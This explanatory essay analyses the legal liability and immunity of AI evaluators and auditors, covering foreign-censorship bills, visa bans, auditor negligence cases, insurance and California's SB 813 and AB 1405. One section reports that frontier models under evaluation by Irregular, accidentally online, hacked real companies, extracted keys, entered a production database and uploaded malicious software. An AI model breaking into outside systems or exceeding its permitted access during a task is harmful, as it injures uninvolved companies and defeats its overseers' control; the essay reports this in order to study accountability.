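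Wyoming's legislators took up the idea but weakened it. Their bill created a right to sue foreign states and international organisations, stopped state courts from enforcing certain foreign judgments, and barred state employees from helping foreign authorities to collect. It did not change federal immunity law, because a state cannot override an act of Congress, so most suits under the bill would have ended as 4chan's did. Allaire reports that the chairman of the committee handling the bill could not say what it would achieve. The state's House of Representatives passed it by 46 votes to 12 in February 2026, but Legilist's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026) lists it as having failed on 3 March. A working draft for the 2027 session, the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026), would revive it.

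The 2026 bill's definition of censorship was broad enough to apply to AI regulators. It covered any "formal demand" by a foreign state or international organisation that had a "substantial effect" of restricting expression and that an American court could not constitutionally enforce. American courts have not settled how far free speech protects what an AI model writes. If they ruled that it protects a model's answers, a developer could argue that an order to stop a model from answering certain questions was censorship. It would be much harder to argue that about a request to inspect the model's safety tests.

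Unlike Wyoming, Congress could create an exception to foreign immunity, and the Cato Institute's *The GRANITE Act* supports two federal bills that would do so. The federal GRANITE bill would let Americans sue once a foreign state had punished them or served them with an order or demand, while the HOMEFRONT bill would let them sue only after a foreign court had imposed a punishment. Both would also stop American courts from enforcing foreign censorship orders, as a 2010 law already does for foreign libel judgments.

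Cato, a libertarian think tank, argues that doing nothing leaves small companies alone against foreign governments, and that lawsuits would harm Americans less than tariffs would. It accepts that other countries might retaliate by suing American officials but thinks such suits would only make those countries look worse, which is a weak answer for an official who has to defend against one. In *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act*, the R Street Institute sympathises with the Wyoming bill's aim but doubts that a state legislature should act on it, or that private lawsuits are the best way to enforce it.

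The bills' ban on enforcing foreign penalties would do little harm, since judges mostly refuse to enforce them already, and a clear statute would spare companies some doubt. Letting companies sue a foreign regulator would do much more harm, because CAISI could not expect immunity abroad for its own tests if Congress had taken immunity away from AISI and the AI Office in US courts.

### Visa bans

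Immunity from suit does not include a right to enter the country, and the US government has denied entry to people it links to European rules on online platforms. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) describes the events. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for censoring Americans. On 5 December the European Commission fined the platform X about $140 million for breaking transparency rules. Later that month Rubio barred five people from the United States.

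Only one of the five, the former European commissioner Thierry Breton, had held public office. He had warned X's owner, Elon Musk, that the platform would face penalties if it did not curb illegal content. The other four ran private organisations that study online hate and disinformation or help its targets. One of them, Imran Ahmed, was a permanent resident of the United States and needed an emergency court order to prevent his detention. A State Department cable that month told consular officers to look for visa applicants who had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or "trust and safety", and to try to find them ineligible.

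The government's case is strongest for officials like Breton. Countries have always chosen which foreigners to admit, and a visa ban pressures the person responsible without breaching anyone's immunity or suing a foreign state. The government also argued that judges should defer to it on immigration, and that its policy concerned the conduct of people who assist foreign censorship, not research or opinion.

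On 14 July 2026 Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy in a case brought by a coalition of about 500 researchers and organisations. He found that it probably violated free speech, because it punished people who favoured more content moderation but not those who opposed it. The government's lawyer had told him that people with no ties to a foreign government had nothing to fear, but could not connect any of the four private targets to one. The judge also wrote that, because of the policy, some of the coalition's foreign members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and the coalition had suspended its events in the United States. The suspension was still in force in November, when a further order clarified its scope, according to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, the case page of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition.

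The ruling helps private AI evaluators from abroad more than government ones. The judge objected to the treatment of private researchers and advocates. He suspended Rubio's policy but not the immigration statute behind it, so Rubio can still use the statute to exclude a particular foreign official. AISI's staff have no protection like the treaty rule that prevents last-minute removal of chemical weapons inspectors, so the United States could end AISI's visits to San Francisco by refusing its staff visas, without disputing their immunity.

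## Claims by outsiders against private auditors

Private auditors don't have the protections that government evaluators have. Immunity belongs to states and to bodies named in a treaty or statute, and the law treats a company that audits AI developers like any other business. An auditor that is a charity has no immunity in California either, because the state's Supreme Court abolished charitable immunity in 1951. An auditor working for a US agency can sometimes share the government's protection, but only for work it did as the agency lawfully instructed.

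Private auditors depend instead on limits to the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm someone. An outsider loses the case if the auditor owed them no such duty, however careless the auditor was. Courts are much less willing to find a duty to people who lost money by relying on a report than to people physically injured by the auditor's work.

### Losses from relying on a report

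In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931), the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. had certified the accounts of a rubber importer and supplied 32 signed copies for it to show to lenders and others. The accounts showed net assets of about $1 million, but the importer was insolvent, and someone there had recorded about $700,000 in customer debts that did not exist. Ultramares, a lender unknown to the accountants, relied on the certificate and lost money when the importer went bankrupt.

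New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless slip could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He let the lender try again with a fraud claim, and said that a grossly careless audit could be evidence that the auditor never really believed its own certificate. Under the version of the rule that New York has applied since 1985, an outsider can win a negligence claim only if the auditor knew that this particular outsider would rely on the report for a particular purpose, and did something that showed it understood this, such as dealing with the outsider directly.

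Most American states use a somewhat broader rule from section 552 of the Second Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law written by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. Under this rule, an auditor owes a duty of care to a limited group of people whom it intends to guide, or knows its client intends to guide, even if it doesn't know their names. They can recover only losses from the kind of transaction the report was meant for. If the auditor has a public duty to provide the information, it owes care to everyone that duty exists to protect, so a law requiring AI audits for the public's benefit could let many more people sue.

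California adopted section 552 in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) and later applied it to credit ratings. CalPERS, the pension fund for the state's public employees, had invested $1.3 billion in three top-rated funds that then collapsed. In 2014, a California appeals court let its claim against the rating agencies proceed, partly because the agencies had prepared the ratings for a limited group of investors. Standard & Poor's and Moody's later settled for a total of $255 million. An AI auditor that gave its report only to selected customers would create a similar limited group. If it published the report instead, it would probably not be liable to most readers, so the rule oddly makes publishing a report safer for the auditor than keeping it confidential.

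The leading English case is *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in an electronics company and then taken it over, relying on audited accounts that showed a profit of about £1.3 million. It claimed that the company had lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the law required the audit to help shareholders together supervise the directors, not to help anyone decide which shares to buy. To win, an investor must show that the auditor knew the investor would receive its report in connection with a particular transaction and would probably rely on it. More generally, English judges ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the relationship was close enough, and whether it is fair to impose a duty.

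New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted a more generous rule in 1983. It let outsiders recover if they had received the audited accounts from the company for a proper business purpose and their reliance was foreseeable. The state's legislature reversed the rule in 1995.

### One wrong finding and three victims

Suppose a developer in San Francisco hires an auditor to check the controls meant to stop attackers from taking over its model. The auditor carelessly overlooks an unprotected administrator account and passes the controls. The developer publishes the report. It also sends the report, with the auditor's knowledge, to a payments company that wants reassurance before signing a contract. Attackers then use that account to take over the model.

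An investor who bought shares after reading the report on the developer's website loses $800,000. The payments company loses $3 million. The hijacked model also gives a hospital the wrong dose for a patient who has never heard of the auditor, and her treatment costs her $200,000.

| Rule | Investor | Payments company | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ultramares*, as New York now applies it | Loses | Wins only if the auditor also dealt with it directly | Separate rule for injuries |
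| Section 552 | Loses | Wins | Separate rule for injuries |
| *Caparo* | Loses | Probably wins | Uncertain, but better placed than the investor |
| New Jersey's rule of 1983 | Probably wins | Wins | Separate rule for injuries |

The patient did not rely on the auditor, but section 324A of the same Restatement may not require her to. It covers people who carelessly perform a service for a client when that service is needed to protect others. They are liable for physical harm if, for example, the client relied on them. The patient could argue that the developer stopped looking for weaknesses because the auditor had told it there were none. California's courts have been fairly sympathetic to such claims. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), an appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

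English courts also treat injured people more generously than owners of lost property. In 1998 the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger hurt in a crash. Three years earlier, the House of Lords had held that a ship inspection society owed no duty to cargo owners after its surveyor allowed a cracked ship to sail and it sank with their cargo. The Lords did not want to disrupt the way insurers and international rules already divided losses at sea. No such settled arrangement exists for AI, so the cargo case may be a weak defence for an AI auditor.

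All three victims would also have to prove that the audit was careless, which means showing what a careful auditor would have done. Accountants have detailed professional standards for this. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) lists the difficulty of setting performance standards among the reasons AI audits are hard to carry out. The lack of standards hurts claimants most, but it also means that a good auditor cannot defend itself simply by showing that it followed them.

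The investor would have a much stronger claim if the report formed part of a public share offering. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, an expert that agrees to be named as having certified part of a company's registration statement is liable for errors in that part. Buyers usually do not have to prove that they read it, and the expert can avoid liability only by proving that it investigated reasonably. Frontier developers are now preparing to sell shares to the public, so an evaluator without good insurance would be wise to refuse to be named as an expert in their registration statements.

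### Breast implants and the certifier

Some auditors certify a company's processes without testing everything it makes. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, did this for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. EU law allowed PIP to sell its implants only after an approved private body had examined their design and PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits in ten years and announced each one in advance. PIP meanwhile filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, about 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants.

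PIP collapsed, and its insurance covered only harm that occurred in France. For most of the women, TÜV Rheinland was the only defendant left with money.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued it in Germany for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the industrial silicone if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case (C-219/15) that a certifier has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or read the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a product may not comply with the rules must take all the steps necessary to do its job. The Court added that certifiers' work is meant to protect patients, but that when a patient can sue depends on national law. Schmitt lost in Germany later that year. In 2020 Germany's highest civil court accepted in another PIP case that such claims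 are possible in principle.

French courts changed direction several times:

| Date | Court | Claimants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | About 1,700 women and several distributors | TÜV Rheinland liable; €3,000 for each woman as a first payment |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | The same case | Not liable |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | 20,000 women in a second case | Liable; €60 million in first payments |
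| October 2018 | Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court | The first case | Cancelled the 2015 judgment and ordered a rehearing |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | The first case, by then about 2,700 women | TÜV Rheinland negligent |

More than seven years therefore passed between the first judgment and the ruling on negligence at the rehearing. The €3,000 payments were only advances, and courts still had to determine each woman's losses. TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that it did its job properly and that PIP deceived it.

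On this reasoning, someone who certifies a developer's safety practices would probably have no duty to test every model unless the law or the contract required it, but would risk liability by ignoring warning signs. Suppose a developer says that it ran its full set of safety tests before each of ten releases, but its computing bills show enough activity for only four. If an untested model hurt someone, a certifier that saw the bills and asked no questions would have a weak defence, while one that never saw them would have a better defence. This gives certifiers an incentive not to look. The EU has since reduced that incentive for medical devices by requiring unannounced audits at least once every five years.

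### Irregular's tests reach real companies

PIP's victims blamed a certifier for failing to stop someone else's wrongdoing, but in 2026 an evaluator's own tests damaged outsiders. Irregular, which tests models for several frontier developers, designed an exercise in which a model helps a malicious employee break into a company's database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented the company's name and gave the model addresses inside a simulated network. The name matched a real internet domain that their background check had missed, and internet access was on by mistake.

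In a few runs, models attacked the real domain. They exploited weaknesses, extracted passwords or keys, and got into a production database. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and were hard to spot because they usually came after hundreds of steps.

Meta admitted on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* adds that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, reportedly altered the victim's internal environment.

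Google was the last to come forward, confirming in September that Gemini had inadvertently broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular said it had told the developers in late July. *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (Globes, 2026) reports that Google's models stopped once they identified a website as real.

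Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed breaches in Irregular's tests. Anthropic said the cause was a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left its models with internet access, although they had been told they had none. One of those models uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

Irregular has accepted most of the blame. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributes the breaches to human error and time pressure, and says his staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended. But the misunderstanding involved the developers too, and a developer could have checked for itself whether its model was online.

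Irregular also says all the disclosures concern one underlying issue. The security expert Alan Woodward objected in The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The distinction could matter a great deal for insurance, because many policies limit the payout per incident and treat related claims as one.

### Dividing the blame between evaluator and developer

A breached company's best claim would be for negligence against Irregular. Anyone who runs hacking agents can foresee that the agents may harm a real company if they get online, and Lahav's admissions would make carelessness fairly easy to prove. The claim could still fail if the company's losses were purely financial, because Californian courts usually reject negligence claims for such losses between strangers. Those courts have not settled whether corrupted data counts as damaged property.

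The claim against the developer is harder to make. A company that hires an independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's mistakes, though it can be if the work is unusually dangerous. It is liable for its own carelessness, such as failing to agree in writing whether the test would have internet access or failing to look at what its model did.

Neither defendant could avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, because California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, removes that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the system. Defendants can still argue about foreseeability and other people's fault. ImmuniWeb, a security company, considers it unsettled whether the evaluator, the developer or both owe the main duty to the breached companies. The jury consultant Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*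 that jurors may treat even unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards.

Suppose a breached company spends $600,000 on repairs and proves that both the evaluator and the developer were negligent. The jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the evaluator, 25 per cent on the developer and 15 per cent on the company itself, whose security was poor. Irregular has said that the real domain lacked several common protections, so such a deduction is realistic. The company can recover $510,000. Under Californian law it can collect all of that from either defendant, and would probably choose the developer, which has more money. The developer could then claim the evaluator's $360,000 share from the evaluator, unless their contract divided the cost differently.

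Computer-misuse law fits these facts less well. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intentional access without authorisation, and Irregular's staff thought the target was their own simulation. The Act lets victims sue if they meet certain conditions, usually a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, but it excludes claims for negligently designed software. California's equivalent requires someone to access a computer knowingly. Assembly Bill 316 removes a defence, but a plaintiff would still have to prove that knowledge, and no court seems to have decided whether a model's apparent understanding counts as its operator's. An evaluator would be in a much worse position if it left the same test running after learning of a breach, or if it deliberately gave hacking agents internet access, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in July.

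### Lawsuits so far

None of the companies breached in Irregular's tests has announced a lawsuit against Irregular or a developer. For *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victim was considering suing and whether the police had contacted them. None answered. The victims may have lost too little to justify suing, or they may have settled privately.

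Campaigners and state governments have sued developers instead. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack, in which Irregular was not involved. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had indicated it would not sue, and that the nonprofit does not claim to have been hacked. This weakens the nonprofit's case, because a private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property. However, the state's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this condition by diverting staff time to deal with the problem.

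Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI, asking the court to stop it from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. If he won, the third party would be an obvious defendant whenever those guardrails failed.

In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders against the five developers and does not name Irregular as a defendant. Like the September suit, it would not compensate any of the breached companies.

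Irregular's business seems to have suffered little. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that it had lost no clients and that its relationships with them were stronger. The next day, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) described its plans for new investment. This is some evidence that reputation alone will not discipline evaluators, although clients may simply have been impressed by how Irregular handled the investigation.

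### Should the law cap what auditors pay?

Auditors commonly ask clients to agree to a cap on liability, sometimes no higher than the fee. The cap binds only the client. If an audit test hacks into another company's systems, that company can still claim its full loss because it never signed the contract. An auditor that wants protection from outsiders' claims needs an indemnity from the developer, insurance or a change in the law.

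Financial auditors have won some legal limits on their liability, mostly to the companies they audit. British law has allowed them to agree caps with those companies since 2008, but shareholders must approve each agreement, it can cover only one year's accounts, and a court can raise the cap if it is unfairly low. In Germany, a statute sets the caps. The German parliament changed them after the scandal at Wirecard, a payments company whose accounts included €1.9 billion that probably never existed. It raised the cap for ordinary carelessness in auditing a listed company from €4 million to €16 million, and removed the cap for gross negligence.

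Supporters of caps argue that a single mistake can destroy a useful firm. Laventhol & Horwath, then one of the largest American accounting firms, went bankrupt in 1990 because of lawsuits over its audits. The danger is greater for AI evaluators, which are mostly small. Irregular has about 50 employees. METR cannot raise its prices to cover the risk because it takes no payment for its evaluations. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, argued that making auditors absolutely liable would wrongly assume that they can detect new kinds of risk, in a comment quoted in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. It preferred to share liability among auditors, developers, and companies that deploy AI, so that each has a reason to be diligent.

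The case against liability caps is that auditors who must pay for the harm they cause will try harder to prevent it. This is persuasive for small and medium losses, but it fails when the harm far exceeds the auditor's assets.

Suppose an extra safety check costs an evaluator $200,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $100 million accident from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The check is worthwhile, since it prevents an average of $900,000 of harm a year. But if the evaluator owns only $10 million, it cannot lose more than that, so the check saves it an average of $90,000 a year. The evaluator would therefore save money by skipping the check, even if its liability were unlimited.

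If the evaluator had to carry $50 million of insurance, the check would save the insurer an average of $450,000 a year, and the insurer could refuse cover or charge more if the evaluator skipped it. Among small evaluators, compulsory insurance would therefore improve safety more than unlimited liability would. A legislature could reasonably also cap liability at the insured amount for honest mistakes and leave it uncapped for recklessness. If an accident caused greater losses than the insured amount, victims would need to recover the rest from the developer.

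### Can AI auditors buy insurance?

Companies that test clients' computer security routinely buy professional liability insurance, and AI evaluators, who do similar work, can probably buy it too. An evaluator would need to check the policy carefully, because insurers may exclude damage caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These apply to general business policies, not professional ones, but they show that some insurers are wary of covering AI risks.

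The German reinsurer Munich Re has covered failures of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling AI liability cover backed by Lloyd's of London. These products are mainly for businesses that make or use AI. No insurer seems to advertise a policy for evaluators of frontier models, and there are too few past claims to price one with much confidence.

The EU's AI Act requires the private bodies that certify certain high-risk AI systems to carry appropriate liability insurance, unless their government takes on the liability. This rule assumes that these auditors can get insurance. The Act sets no minimum amount of coverage, and these bodies do not certify frontier models as such.

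Insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe, however. Platkin LLP's complaint cites a share-offering filing in which Anthropic warns that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can underwrite. The warning is plausible, although companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in such filings. If insurers cannot cover Anthropic for such an event, they are very unlikely to cover an evaluator with 50 employees.

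The nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s, when suppliers feared that one reactor accident would bankrupt them. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy insurance that also protects their suppliers and contractors. If the damages from an accident exceed one reactor's cover, operators must contribute to a shared pool, and the total now available is about $16 billion. A similar law for AI could make developers buy cover that includes their evaluators, so that a company hacked during a test could claim without proving whether the developer or the evaluator had left internet access on. But evaluators would have less reason to be careful, unless the insurer or the developer could recover some of the money from a reckless evaluator.

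## Private auditors licensed by the state

In California, public bodies and their employees are generally not liable for negligent safety inspections of someone else's property. But the state's definition of "employee" excludes independent contractors, so people can still sue a private firm that does the same inspection for the state. Now that governments are starting to license private firms to audit AI developers, legislators have to decide whether licensed auditors should get any of the state's immunity.

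A licensed auditor does work that officials would otherwise do, and it faces the same angry companies. But it chose the work, usually charges for it and can buy insurance. American stock exchanges, the regulator of American accountants and a certifier of ships have all claimed the legal protection of a state they work for or alongside, and each claim had a different outcome.

### Stock exchanges that also regulate

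American stock exchanges are businesses, but federal law also makes them police their own markets. They write rules for the firms that trade on them, punish firms that break the rules and delist companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises them. Federal judges, rather than any statute, gave the exchanges immunity for this work, reasoning that the SEC would be immune if it did the same work itself.

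The immunity is very strong. In *Sparta Surgical v. NASD* (1998), Nasdaq had suspended trading in a small medical company's shares on the day the company was selling new ones to the public. The federal appeals court for California held that the NASD, which ran Nasdaq, was immune even if it had acted capriciously. In 2005 the federal appeals court in New York refused to make an exception for alleged fraud. An AI auditor with the power to block a model's release would benefit from such a rule, since a developer could lose a great deal from one wrong decision and sue over it.

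Whatever its motives, an exchange is immune from lawsuits over harm it causes while regulating, but not over harm it causes while running its business. In *Weissman v. NASD* (2007), an investor who had lost money on WorldCom could sue over advertisements in which Nasdaq had promoted the company, because advertising served Nasdaq's own business. The distinction is harder to apply to technology. After Nasdaq's software failed during Facebook's share offering in 2012, a federal judge let investors sue over the design and testing of the software, but not over Nasdaq's decision to let trading continue.

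The SEC can still punish an exchange that private parties cannot sue, and it fined Nasdaq $10 million over Facebook's initial public offering. That supervision makes the exchange's immunity easier to accept, but California does not yet have a comparable supervisor for AI auditors.

### The accountants' regulator

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation and its staff are not federal employees, but 15 U.S.C. § 7215 gives staff carrying out an investigation the same immunity from civil liability as federal employees would have in similar circumstances.

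A court can apply this rule without a theory of public functions by checking whether the defendant works for the PCAOB, whether the claim arose from an investigation, and whether a federal employee would be immune. The rule does not address whether the PCAOB itself is immune. It also has no provision for the United States to replace the employee as defendant, as happens with federal employees, so it is unclear who would pay the victim.

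The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year but opens an investigation only when it suspects a violation. Congress made documents from both inspections and investigations confidential, but in the same section it mentioned only investigations when it granted immunity. A PCAOB inspector on a routine visit is therefore probably not covered. Most AI audits would also be routine, so a legislature that copied the wording would leave most of its auditors unprotected.

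### A ship certifier in an Italian court

In February 2006 the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in the Red Sea, killing more than 1,000 people. The ship flew Panama's flag, and two Italian companies in the Rina group had inspected and certified it on Panama's behalf. Survivors and relatives sued the companies in Genoa, where both had their headquarters. Rina replied that it had exercised Panama's sovereign powers and so shared Panama's immunity.

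The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in *LG v. Rina* (C-641/18, 2020). Rina would need to have used public powers, meaning powers beyond those private parties normally have over one another, and acting for a state was not enough to show this. It had worked for a fee under a commercial contract, checking the ship against requirements that Panama chose and interpreted. Rina could withdraw a certificate, which would keep a ship in port, but the Court attributed that effect to Panama's law, not to any decision-making power of Rina's. It left the final check on the facts to the court in Genoa.

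### The five acts again

Suppose a licensed auditor's employee commits each of the five acts in San Francisco. The table shows whether the victim could bring a civil claim if the law there followed each of these models.

| Act | Stock-exchange rule | PCAOB rule | *Rina* test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injures a cyclist on the way to work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carelessly leaks a trade secret | Probably not, if the leak was part of regulatory work | Not against the employee, if it arose from an investigation | Yes |
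| Publishes a damaging finding that is wrong | No | Not against the employee, if it arose from an investigation | Yes |
| Takes a bribe to clear a model | Possibly not, because motive is irrelevant | Probably, because a bribe is outside the job | Yes |
| Runs a test that escapes | Uncertain; the Facebook case suggests yes | Not against the employee, if it arose from an investigation | Yes |

The entries under *Rina* are for an auditor that only tests and reports. They would change if the auditor could order a developer to stop a release. The *Rina* test therefore gives an auditor more protection only as it gets more power, which seems about right for AI. If officials decide whether to stop a release after reading the auditor's report, they already have whatever immunity that decision warrants.

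The US Supreme Court has considered whether private contractors need immunity to do public work properly. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), it held five to four that guards at a privately run prison in Tennessee could not use the immunity that state guards have against many constitutional claims. The majority thought private firms had less need of immunity because a timid firm could lose its contract to a bolder competitor and insurance would protect its staff. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Court unanimously gave the same immunity to a private lawyer hired by a California city to help with an internal investigation. Without it, he would have been the only one left to sue, because the city employees he worked with were immune.

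Large accounting firms that audit AI developers would resemble the prison company, because they have competitors and insurance. An individual expert whom a state agency brings in for a week looks more like the lawyer. METR falls between the two, because it has little competition and no paying clients.

### Inspection plans leaked to KPMG

The PCAOB's rule gives no protection against prosecution, and one of its inspectors was prosecuted over leaks to the accounting firm KPMG. KPMG had done badly in PCAOB inspections, and between 2015 and 2017 it obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Brian Sweet took some of this information with him when he left the PCAOB for KPMG. Cynthia Holder passed him more before following him there. Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG, supplied further lists. KPMG staff then went back over the listed audits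 to fix any problems before the inspectors arrived.

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged six people in January 2018. Sweet and Holder pleaded guilty. In March 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Wada to nine months in prison and Middendorf to a year and a day. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating on its internal training tests.

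Wire fraud requires the defendant to take money or property, and prosecutors had treated the inspection lists as the PCAOB's property. In December 2022, in a different case, the federal appeals court in New York held that a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates were not property, because the agency's interest in them was regulatory. That ruling undermined the case against Middendorf and Wada, whose appeals were pending, and their convictions appear to have been set aside in 2023.

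An AI auditor's employee could send a developer next month's test questions in the hope of a job there, and the developer could then train its model to pass. A prosecutor who relied on general fraud law would have to argue that the questions were property, which might be harder if the auditor was doing the state's work. A developer's trade secrets are much more clearly property. A licensing law could avoid the property question by making it a crime to leak test plans.

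### How California dropped its shield for developers

California has considered several ways to give legal effect to private audits. Its Senate Bill 813 began as a safe harbour for AI developers. The March 2025 version would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers, then called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Anyone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model could have used the certificate as a complete defence, unless the misconduct was intentional.

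The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The analysis adds that the bill would reward companies for not examining a certified product, because a company that knew of a danger might look as if it had intended the harm.

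Suppose that fixing a flaw costs a developer $5 million and cuts the chance of $100 million in harm from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If the developer has to pay for the harm, the fix saves it $8 million on average, which is more than the fix costs. If a certificate blocks the victims' claims, the fix saves it nothing in damages, though the developer might still make it to protect its reputation or keep the certificate.

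The bill gave certifiers no immunity of their own, but its wording may have protected them by accident. The defence was available in any lawsuit over harm caused by a certified model and was not limited to developers, so a careless certifier might have defended itself by citing its own certificate. The bill's only penalty for a bad certifier was the loss of its designation. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself and thought that only a handful of organisations would qualify.

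Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue companies, objected that courts could already take good standards into account, and that victims should not lose their rights when the standards were poor. At the committee's hearing stage in April 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A victim could overcome this presumption with contrary evidence, and companies that only used the model would no longer benefit.

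The enacted text, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, is weaker still. Under the version reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect on a victim's lawsuit against the developer | Penalty for a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The certificate defeats the claim unless the harm was intentional | Loss of designation |
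| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes due care until the victim produces contrary evidence | Loss of designation |
| Enacted in September 2026 | The court can consider the audit along with other evidence | Suspension or loss of designation |

Courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, as a law firm's article on Mondaq suggests, but the clause doesn't favour either side. A clean audit would help a developer argue that it had been careful. If the audit found a flaw and the developer ignored it, the audit would be strong evidence for the victim.

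### What an IVO answers for

The enacted SB 813 gives auditors no immunity and creates no new right to sue them, so the ordinary negligence rules for auditors apply. The closest it comes to protecting them is a clause under which the new chapter of law does not "establish liability solely for failure to comply with a standard". An auditor that departed from a state standard could cite this clause to argue that it is not liable for the departure alone, but a victim could still offer the departure as evidence of negligence.

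The law relies on designation and reporting instead. California's Government Operations Agency must write rules for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), suspending them, and ending their designation. In writing these rules, it must consider failures to follow standards, serious misstatements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's honesty or competence. The March 2025 version also let the attorney general revoke a designation if a certified model caused significant harm. The enacted list omits that ground, which is fairer to an auditor that was careful but certified a model that caused harm anyway.

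Each IVO must also report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and any changes in how it is run. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. The IVO can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the redactions in any published version and keep the full text for five years. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

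Losing the designation may do an auditor little harm. The scheme is voluntary, as Senator McNerney's office emphasises, so nobody in California has to hire an IVO. An auditor that lost its status could keep auditing unless the agency also removed it from the separate register of auditors.

### Registration in California and compulsory audits in Illinois

Assembly Bill 1405, signed on the same day, creates that register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, and may not take on an audit if a financial or personal interest is likely to affect their judgement. They may not punish employees who report wrongdoing. Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which can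 investigate, strike an auditor off the register and refer it to the attorney general. The digest mentions neither an immunity for auditors nor a new right for victims to sue them.

The ban on job-seeking would have covered Wada, who was seeking a job at KPMG while leaking plans for inspecting the firm. But the ban lasts only as long as the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait a year after the audit before joining the company. Without that wait, an auditor can be lenient in the hope of an offer and apply once the report is finished.

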